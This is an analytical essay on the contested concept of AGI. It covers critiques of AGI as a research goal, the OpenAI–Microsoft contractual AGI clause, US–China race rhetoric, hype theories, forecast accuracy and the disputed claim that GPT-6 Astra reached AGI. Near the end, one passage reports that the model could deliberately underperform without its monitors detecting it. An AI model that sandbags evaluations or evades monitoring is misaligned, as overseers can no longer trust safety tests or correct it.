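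If the field must have one overarching goal, the paper proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is even vaguer than AGI. It is a good example of the illusion of consensus, because nearly everyone agrees with it, including the companies the paper criticises, but they disagree about what it requires. The paper argues that democratic deliberation could make the goal more specific. That may be right, but people could deliberate about AGI as well.

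### How much of this is about AGI?

According to the paper, its points apply to research goals more broadly. One can test how much of the argument depends on AGI by substituting another ambitious goal, such as curing cancer.

Most of the traps remain in cancer research, where money and fashion influence which cancers get studied, patients often have little say, and doctors must make ethical choices about whom to treat first and which side effects are acceptable. One of the paper's examples of exclusion is image software that labelled Black people as gorillas. Nobody needed to believe in AGI to build that software, and abandoning AGI as a goal wouldn't fix it or give universities more chips.

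Bad science also exists in cancer research, but the problem is worse for AGI because progress is harder to check. An oncologist can check whether a tumour has shrunk, whereas nobody can check whether a model is 40% of the way to AGI. The illusion of consensus is also worse for AGI, which has no agreed definition, while doctors roughly agree on what a cure would be. Generality debt is the trap most closely tied to AGI because generality is part of the goal, but a company that sells a general-purpose model can put off the same decisions without mentioning AGI.

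The paper claims that AGI makes things *worse*, which is a comparison, but it supports this claim only with arguments and examples. It doesn't compare research aimed at AGI with other AI research, for instance by checking which results replicate more often. Its case is therefore fairly strong for the illusion of consensus and generality debt, plausible for bad science, and weak for the other three.

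### Driving towards a region without a border

Even a vague target can guide people. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a region that we can drive towards even though its borders are unclear. Someone driving from London to the Scottish Highlands can tell that reaching Edinburgh is progress without knowing exactly where the Highlands begin.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a goal is useless without a sharp definition, but it works best when the goal is far away. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses a similar picture to reach the opposite conclusion. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and says it was useful to point at the cloud when every AI system was far outside it. Now the best systems are inside it, meeting some people's definitions of AGI but not others'.

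Machines' abilities have improved very unevenly. If they had improved evenly, as a child's do between preschool and a doctorate, machines might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. But a model that gets better at mathematics and no better at learning a new job gets closer to AGI on only some definitions, so the goal of continuing towards AGI no longer gives researchers a clear direction.

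Toner would rather name the particular change that matters and say why. Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, AI as adaptable as people could cause massive job losses, and AI that no longer needed people for its energy or chips could survive without us. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra also asks for clearer milestones. Both expect advanced AI to matter enormously, so one can accept much of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say about specificity without sharing their doubts about AGI.

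Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in AI Snake Oil. They argue that AGI is not a milestone, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. On their view, it hardly matters that we can't identify the threshold for AGI, because nothing in particular happens when a system crosses it.

Irving's comparison is also no argument against the call for many goals. Researchers may know the way to AGI, as a driver may know the way to the Highlands, but that is no reason for all of them to pursue it.

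### What researchers thought in 2025

Critics of AGI often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Salvaggio reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Also, 77% preferred prioritizing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

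The 76% figure may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31%, for example, took those on robots and other embodied AI. The question was also about whether scaling would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive, so it doesn't quite support Salvaggio's headline that most researchers don't believe AGI is imminent. Someone could have doubted scaling and still expected a breakthrough the following year. Respondents also probably defined AGI differently from one another, which is another case of the illusion of consensus.

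*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) repeats a now-standard argument for doubting language models, which comes from its co-author Yann LeCun. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* tokens in a row are all right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that is about 37% for 100 tokens but one in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens, so long answers should nearly always fail.

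The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't repair them. A model that detects a bad step can go back and try another. Since the survey, AI models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which takes long chains of correct reasoning. Astra has also learned unfamiliar games without instructions. Respondents who answered "unlikely" because they thought language models couldn't do such things were wrong.

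That doesn't settle AAAI's question, however. Developers used much more computing power, but they also trained models to reason at length and built software that lets the models use tools and keep notes. In early 2025, some respondents may have counted these as "current approaches" and others as new ideas needed in addition to scaling. The survey is a good record of what a mostly academic group believed then, but it is little help in judging how far the systems of late 2026 can go.

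### Keeping the ambition and dropping the word

Several people who run AI companies dislike the term "AGI" but still want to build something very like it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (quoted in *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei*). He prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering".

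Amodei has also compared "AGI" with "supercomputer", a loose word for computers much faster than today's. He argues that we didn't cross a threshold one day and suddenly have supercomputers. He believes in AGI if the term means that AI will keep improving until it is smarter than people and then improve further, but he calls it a "meaningless buzzword" if it means a discrete point. Keith Schacht, who quotes the comparison, points out that Amodei himself then describes something close to a discrete point, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years, a forecast that requires some idea of what would count as arrival.

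The new name, "powerful AI", hasn't stopped people from using "AGI" either. Salvaggio quotes Amodei's phrase "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" as a definition of AGI, although Amodei was describing powerful AI.

Like Melanie Mitchell, LeCun objects to the "general" in AGI. While he was at Meta, his team called its aim Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI. He explained in a talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that "human intelligence is actually quite specialized". He has since co-founded AMI Labs, which is developing world models, systems that predict how their surroundings will change and what an action would do. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, avoids both "AGI" and "superintelligence" because neither has a useful definition, according to *AMI Labs CEO Alexandre LeBrun avoids terms like AGI and superintelligence* (2026). "Advanced Machine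 Intelligence" does not seem to be better defined.

Goldfeder and colleagues make the fullest case for a new term. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program. We call him good because we compare him with other people, and they think we call ourselves general for the same reason. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

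They are right about the limits, but as Goertzel replied to Mitchell, one system can be more general than another without being able to do everything. They also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about have a lot in common, which is why training on text helps a model with both law and programming.

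Their argument for specialisation is stronger. A system that has to learn many unrelated tasks can get worse at each of them, and AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore don't want the same AI to predict protein structures and do our laundry. However, they accept that one system might do both if it had specialised parts, and many large models already send different inputs to different parts of their networks.

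Goldfeder and colleagues propose to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast it learns. This goal is more precise than most definitions of AGI, and it would stop developers from treating human performance as the end point. But they admit that it closely resembles Chollet's definition of general intelligence, which also concerns learning. They also don't settle what makes a task "useful", the question Blili-Hamelin and colleagues most want debated in public. SAI is harder to reach than most versions of AGI, and it is still a single goal for the whole field.

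## How companies, investors and governments use the word

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, agreed that some of their rights and payments would change once AGI existed. For almost seven years, they therefore could not stop using the term, as researchers who dislike it can, and they had to settle who would judge whether AGI existed.

### A clause in a contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power but didn't want to become a company that built products, so it decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The licence did not cover AGI itself. OpenAI was a nonprofit with a new profit-making arm, and it presumably wanted to sell ordinary software to an investor without handing over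 AGI, which was meant to benefit everyone.

The nonprofit's board was responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI, which its Charter defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. VentureBeat asked what it would mean for six directors to settle this "for OpenAI, and therefore, the world". Legally, their decision would have affected only OpenAI and Microsoft, but it could have hurt Microsoft badly. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents, many from Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies, reports that declaring AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's future models.

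The weakness of the OpenAI board's position became clear in November 2023, when four directors fired Sam Altman, employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but while Altman negotiated his return, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, discussed candidates for a new board with him by text message. Scott answered one name with "Strong strong no". Microsoft had therefore helped choose the directors who still had the formal power to end its access by declaring AGI.

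By then the two companies had also agreed on a stricter test. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under their 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The contract also included the Charter's wording, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*.

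The profit test makes sense as protection for an investor, because it stopped OpenAI from ending the arrangement before it could afford to pay Microsoft back, but it is an odd way to describe a machine. OpenAI could have met it by selling enough advertising around a mediocre chatbot, and a system that matched every scientist would have failed it if its owner could only give the results away. The test also depended on what the systems were capable of earning, so someone would have had to forecast their profits.

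*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports later testimony in Musk's case that Microsoft's target return on its $13 billion was $92 billion, and that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors what they were due. From 2025 the target would rise by 20% a year, on top of inflation, until OpenAI met it. After four rises, Microsoft's share would have been $92 billion × 1.2⁴, or about $191 billion, before inflation. If the threshold for AGI followed the investors' entitlements, as the reported wording suggests, it would have more than doubled in four years even if nobody's view of intelligence had changed.

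Accounts conflict on what Microsoft stood to lose if AGI was declared. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Musk's lawyer also told the court that the 2023 terms gave Microsoft access to AGI. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with GeekWire's report that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off, and with how hard Microsoft later bargained over the clause.

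The dispute became public in 2025. OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI, according to Slashdot's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, while Nadella had dismissed such self-declared milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, as Fortune (2025) noted when the two sides settled.

Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2025) published that October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. If the panel agreed with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods (which would end in 2030 anyway) and its share of OpenAI's revenue. That share was reportedly 20%, and OpenAI's revenue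 in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so losing it would have cost Microsoft about $4 billion a year.

Neither company explained how the panel would reach a verdict. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that they had published no definition, criteria or names. In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but they still did not say what it was.

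Two months later the clause was gone. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it pays Microsoft the same percentage until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the phrase about progress that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported its removal as fact.

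Under Microsoft's new deal with OpenAI, nobody is responsible for deciding whether AGI exists, and nothing in the published terms changes if it does. Microsoft lost nothing when OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that he thought the company had reached AGI. Microsoft is also building its own rival models, which Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, treats as the main result of the deal.

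### Raising money and hiring

OpenAI has often said it needs money to build AGI. When Microsoft first invested, Altman predicted that AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history" and praised Microsoft for sharing the vision (Fortune, 2019). In spring 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, and titled its announcement "New funding to build towards AGI". This was the largest round ever raised by a private technology start-up, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025).

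After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a company named after the only product it planned to make. By September it had raised $1 billion, and by the following April investors valued it at about $32 billion, although it had no product on sale.

Executives use the same words to attract staff. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg moved Meta's AI teams into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team that November, days after the new contract allowed it to pursue AGI on its own. A researcher can infer from such a name that the employer intends to pay for very ambitious work. The Singularity Institute, with far less money, had made the same appeal to its visiting fellows.

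The word's effect on investors is less clear. In internal emails reported by GeekWire, Microsoft executives gave ordinary reasons for the company's first investment in OpenAI. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, recalled visiting OpenAI and being unable "to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". By June 2019, however, Scott had compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's and "got very, very worried". Nadella forwarded Scott's email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal. Hood expected Microsoft to make most of its money by selling OpenAI computing power.

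Later investment came with a measurable target. In 2022 Altman told employees that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion, according to notes by Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive. These documents are a biased selection, since Musk's lawyers picked many of them to show that OpenAI had put profit before its mission. But they show that Microsoft, the largest backer of the best-known AGI company, had reasons to invest that didn't depend on AGI.

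Investors don't seem to insist that companies use the term "AGI". Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term. He promises something close to AGI, and that promise may matter much more to investors than the name.

### A race between governments

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Comparisons with the atomic bomb are common. Belsunces Gonçalves cites analysts at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, and argues that this language turns AI companies into strategic assets. Such talk also helps justify projects like Stargate, the $500 billion plan for data centres that President Trump endorsed in January 2025.

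The builders of the atomic bomb knew they had succeeded when it exploded in July 1945. A government racing to build AGI would first have to choose a definition of it, and its rival might choose a different one.

A government racing China to build AGI might also find that China was pursuing something else. The Chinese term usually translated as AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" in the sense of usable for many purposes. *Tongyong* is also the "General" in the Chinese name of General Motors. The phrase can therefore mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as the language models people already use.

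In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The leaders may well have meant models like ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier, though the English translation, "artificial general intelligence", can make this look like a decision to build a machine that matches people at everything. A month later the city of Beijing published measures to promote the same thing, covering chips, training data and the use of large models in medicine, finance and city administration. The national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 likewise set targets for adoption, including the use of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 across more than 70% of the areas it covers.

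Some people in China do mean AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, described AGI as a starting point on the way to superintelligence. The right translation therefore depends on the speaker, and a mistake could do harm. An American official who reads the Politburo's sentence as the start of a race has a reason to speed up, and a Chinese official who then reads the American plans has a reason to do the same. Mark Gubrud warned about this pressure in 1997.

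American officials' own terms have since become harder to interpret. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Trump had issued an order on terminology five days earlier, so the name probably just means an AI task force.

President Trump hadn't adopted the fears that often go with the word. In mid-September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November his view of the danger had softened, but the race with China was still his reason for limiting the response. He said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

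### Promises too far away to check

Belsunces Gonçalves uses the idea of *deep hype* to explain how a word as vague as AGI can be useful to so many people. Ordinary hype follows a new product and usually ends in disappointment within a few years. Deep hype lasts much longer because it promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, and nobody can check that promise now. Investors therefore keep investing when they would have given up on an ordinary product.

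The theory depends on AGI being vague. A new kind of insulin either controls blood sugar or it doesn't, so a company that exaggerates its benefits will struggle to recover when it fails. But a company that has promised AGI can change the application, the date or the definition. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that help to sustain the promise. Four are about the technology: what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

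People fill these gaps with *sociotechnical fictions*, the paper's term for imagined things that people treat as facts because scientists and engineers describe them. The fictions attract attention and money that pays for better products, and those products make the fictions more believable. Frightening fictions do this as well as hopeful ones. Altman, for instance, warns of a future full of powerful AI and co-founded Worldcoin, which offers people a way to prove their identity in that future.

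The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft supports part of this theory. Billions of dollars depended on its definition of AGI, and the two well-advised companies tried a board's judgement, a sum of money and a panel without published criteria before giving up. This is strong evidence that the idea is vague. But Belsunces Gonçalves also claims that the vagueness benefits investors, and it was a danger to Microsoft, the biggest investor. OpenAI could use the vagueness as a threat, and Microsoft spent years bargaining to get rid of it.

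The claim that the promises concern an "undefined future" is also too strong. The paper itself quotes several dates. In 2011 Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and 2,000 days from then is March 2030, while 3,000 is December 2032. Demis Hassabis expected AGI to begin in 2030. Most readers should live to see these dates, but there is no agreed way to tell whether AGI or superintelligence has arrived, so in 2028 Legg's supporters and critics could look at the same machine and both claim to have been right.

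According to Belsunces Gonçalves, changes in these dates often reflect funding cycles and competition. That may be true, but a list of predictions by different people can't show it. A proper test would be to check whether one executive's predicted dates, tracked over several years, got closer before each round of fundraising.

A more serious problem is that much of the paper's argument depends on AGI being infeasible. In most places the paper says only that experts disagree, but in one place it calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". If AGI is feasible, money spent on it could be a reasonable bet on an uncertain technology, as early spending on aircraft was. The paper appeared in 2025, and its statement that AGI is "not rooted in empirical scientific progress" is harder to defend after the mathematical results of 2026.

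The theory is also rather hard to test. Belsunces Gonçalves counts all of the following as signs of deep hype: near and distant dates for AGI, hopes and fears about it, and both demands for regulation and attacks on regulation. On this theory, Marc Andreessen, who thinks that slowing AI down will cost lives, promotes the same programme as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to ban AGI. Both do make AGI seem important. But a theory that fits them equally well is little help in predicting what either will do, and it has some of the flexibility that Belsunces Gonçalves objects to in the concept of AGI.

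### Whether AGI talk excuses private power

The AI Now Institute and the critics Alex Hanna and Emily Bender are more concerned with who has power in the meantime. Their argument goes roughly like this:

- Companies present AGI as something that will arrive whatever the public wants.
- If so, the only question left is who should build it, and objections to a particular data centre or a round of redundancies seem beside the point.
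- Since AGI is also supposed to cure diseases and end poverty, anyone who gets in a company's way seems to be delaying the cure.

AI Now's *Artificial Power* (2025) treats AGI as an argument meant to end all other arguments. In Tech Policy Press, Hanna and Bender describe claims about AGI as cover for abandoning the social contract.

An earlier report for AI Now, by the journalist Brian Merchant, describes OpenAI as a product of the years when interest rates were near zero and Silicon Valley was hunting for "unicorns", start-ups worth at least $1 billion. Low rates make returns promised far in the future more attractive. At 0% interest, $100 in ten years' time is worth $100 today, while at 5% it is worth only about $61. This helps to explain why investors were willing to fund OpenAI in 2019, but not why they funded its largest rounds, which came after most of the sharp rise in American interest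 rates in 2022 and 2023.

The critics have good evidence on accountability. OpenAI promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity, but it privately agreed with Microsoft on what would count as AGI, and the public learned of the $100 billion test only through a leak. An investor helped screen the directors who were supposed to put humanity first, and the companies announced an expert panel without naming its members.

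But the promise has also given outsiders some power to challenge OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed its restructuring in 2025 because it was a charity with a mission, and Musk could sue it for allegedly betraying that mission. Outsiders would have had far fewer grounds to challenge a company that had promised only to make money for its shareholders.

The claim about inevitability is weaker. Race talk does make AGI seem inevitable, since "China will do it anyway" implies that nobody's refusal would make a difference. But Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Amodei have both called for a slowdown, which makes little sense if nobody can affect the pace. One may doubt that they meant it, since neither company stopped, but they did tell the public that there was a choice to make.

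### How the forecasts turned out

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts about AI and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. If talk of AGI were mostly hype, people who believed it should have expected too much. The general public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) missed by the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

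Some of the forecasts were much too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September they had reached 94%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the figure was already $100 billion in July.

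This is good evidence against the claims that AI was about to stall or that nobody would pay for it. It also weakens one of the nine uncertainties. Belsunces Gonçalves, citing AI Now, wrote that AGI had no clear business model, but selling the models that companies have built while pursuing AGI is now a very large business. Revenue isn't profit, though, and a company can sell $50 billion of AI while spending more than that on chips. The customers were also paying for chatbots and coding agents, which are AGI under some definitions but not others.

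Todd found that company leaders overestimated how good AI would be in late 2026, as one would expect of people with something to sell. But their forecasts were still closer than those of the superforecasters, who discounted what they said.

Todd also could not score the promises that the critics complain about most, because a forecast needs a number and a date before anyone can mark it right or wrong. Hassabis has said that AGI could cure terrible diseases and find new sources of energy, after which we would travel to the stars and "colonize the galaxy". A good score on FrontierMath may make the cures a little more likely, but it is almost no evidence about colonizing the galaxy. Todd's claim that people underestimated AI over eighteen months is therefore compatible with Belsunces Gonçalves's claim that some of the grandest promises cannot be checked.

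The accuracy of the forecasts matters even less to the complaint about power. A company that correctly expects to automate a job can still use that forecast as an excuse not to discuss what will happen to the people who do it. If anything, the complaint is stronger if the companies are right about the technology, because a board that no outsider can override matters far more at a company that is about to build AGI than at one that only claims to be.

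## Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, and that people might later date its arrival to "about this model". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That Sunday, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

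Brockman and Huang weren't the first to claim that AGI had arrived. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued the same year that language models had already reached AGI, and Chen, Belkin and colleagues said in early 2026 that AI had human-level intelligence. Those papers and essays gave reasons that other researchers could dispute, whereas Brockman and Huang offered very little argument, although Astra had just been through a long list of tests.

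### What the two men said

Brockman hedged his claim that AGI had arrived. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he invited readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that when a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term any more and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

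A claim that covers three models and lets the audience choose the definition is hard to refute. But Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman pointed to one specific ability, computer use, as the possible start of the AGI era. Previously, an AI usually needed a purpose-built connector for each program it worked with. A model that can read the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard can in principle use any software a person can. This makes AI more general, though Astra still fails fairly often, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

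Huang's post was a reply to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Huang had also declared AGI in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman asked when an AI would be able to start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. Huang answered that it already could, then added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever" (Fortune, 2026). On an earnings call on 26 August, he described the AGI milestone as senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Eleven days later, he announced that the industry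 had reached it.

### The objections

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He was right about the evidence, because the number of chips used to train a model is a measure of its cost and very weak evidence of what it can do.

Other critics went further and denied that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that he would eat his hat if an eight-year-old couldn't beat Astra at something trivial. He is probably right, because the abilities of these models are so uneven. But by this standard, a system that did every scientist's job would not be AGI if it misread clocks.

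Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the magazine that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a reason to withhold judgement, since without a stable definition nobody can rule out that Astra is AGI either.

The consultancy Forrester took the opposite view in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Under criteria it had published in August 2025, an AGI must be able to teach itself, collaborate and build its own tools. Forrester found that Astra builds tools, learns within a single session and collaborates, though unreliably. It judged this enough for "competent AGI", the first of its four stages.

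To its credit, Forrester wrote down its criteria thirteen months in advance, which neither Brockman nor Huang did. But it describes competent AGI as software that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which most people would call narrow AI. Forrester also sells advice on preparing for AGI, and the post ends by offering clients a session.

The AGI Society, which runs an annual research conference on the subject, published its comparison on 10 September. It collected tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and looked for Astra's results on each. For some, including Turing's imitation game, it had to use evidence from earlier GPT models. Another was the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and that nobody had directly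 evaluated Astra on several abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reports that the launch post for GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's most liked ever, and that many of the replies were mostly swearing. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter quoted OpenAI's admission that the model could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it, and wondered whether benchmarks still meant anything. Undetected underperformance is a serious problem for safety tests, but it is no reason to think that Astra's high scores are inflated, because it lowers scores.

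### One model, four verdicts

Whether Astra is AGI depends on the criterion. Here are the verdicts under four of them.

| Criterion | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| It performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for | Yes, but so did the chatbots of 2023 |
| It outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No |
| It solves the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 | Yes with OpenAI's memory software, only partly without it |
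| It completes eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Nobody has shown that it does |

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call a system general if people can give it tasks that its engineers didn't choose. Astra easily meets that standard. While playing ARC-AGI-3's games, it made up a compact notation to track objects, rules and plans. When ARC Prize also let it write and run code, it built a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go.

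OpenAI hasn't published the details of how it built Astra, so outsiders can't be sure what its training covered, but they can still test it on a task they invent. Much weaker models met this criterion in 2023, so anyone who relies on it should say that AGI arrived three years before Huang said it had.

No test directly measures the Charter's economic standard, but the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers part of it. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic listed scores of about 21% for Astra and 41.3% for its own Fable 5.2.

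So Astra failed to match the professional on about four projects in five, and matching is a lower standard than the Charter's. Freelance projects aren't a fair sample of all paid work, and Astra might do better at shorter office tasks. But if manual work counts, a system that did all the jobs people can do entirely from home, and nothing else, would still fall short of the Charter's "most". The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that these made up about 37% of American jobs and paid 46% of all wages.

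News reports of the launch caused confusion by changing the definition of AGI. Fortune wrote that OpenAI had once defined it as doing "all economically valuable work", which would be far harder to achieve. The Next Web attributed the definition "systems generally smarter than humans" to the Charter, but it comes from elsewhere. The Remote Labor Index can't show whether Astra meets that definition.

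Earlier in 2026 the best models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9% with the adapter that preserves its reasoning.

The difference comes mostly from memory. When ARC Prize ran Astra at low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% with the standard software and 98.0% with the adapter. A defender of the higher score can say that the standard software handicaps the model by making it lose its train of thought after every move, which doesn't happen to people. ARC Prize considers both results legitimate. The standard software allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed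 for it. But ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, which Astra failed to do.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet that Marcus and Brundage made on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but they can't use ten completely separate systems.

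The table compares the tasks with Astra's results from around the time of its launch.

| Task | Evidence | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, and know when to laugh | None | Unknown |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | None | Unknown |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts | None | Unknown |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Success at ARC-AGI-3's simple, turn-based games | Close |
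| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Formatted a contract in a demonstration, a much easier job | Unknown |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has different tasks | Doubtful |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | None | Unknown |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | None | Unknown |
| Make a paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discovery | New results on old mathematical problems | Arguable |
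| Turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Formalised the proposed Navier–Stokes proof | Close |

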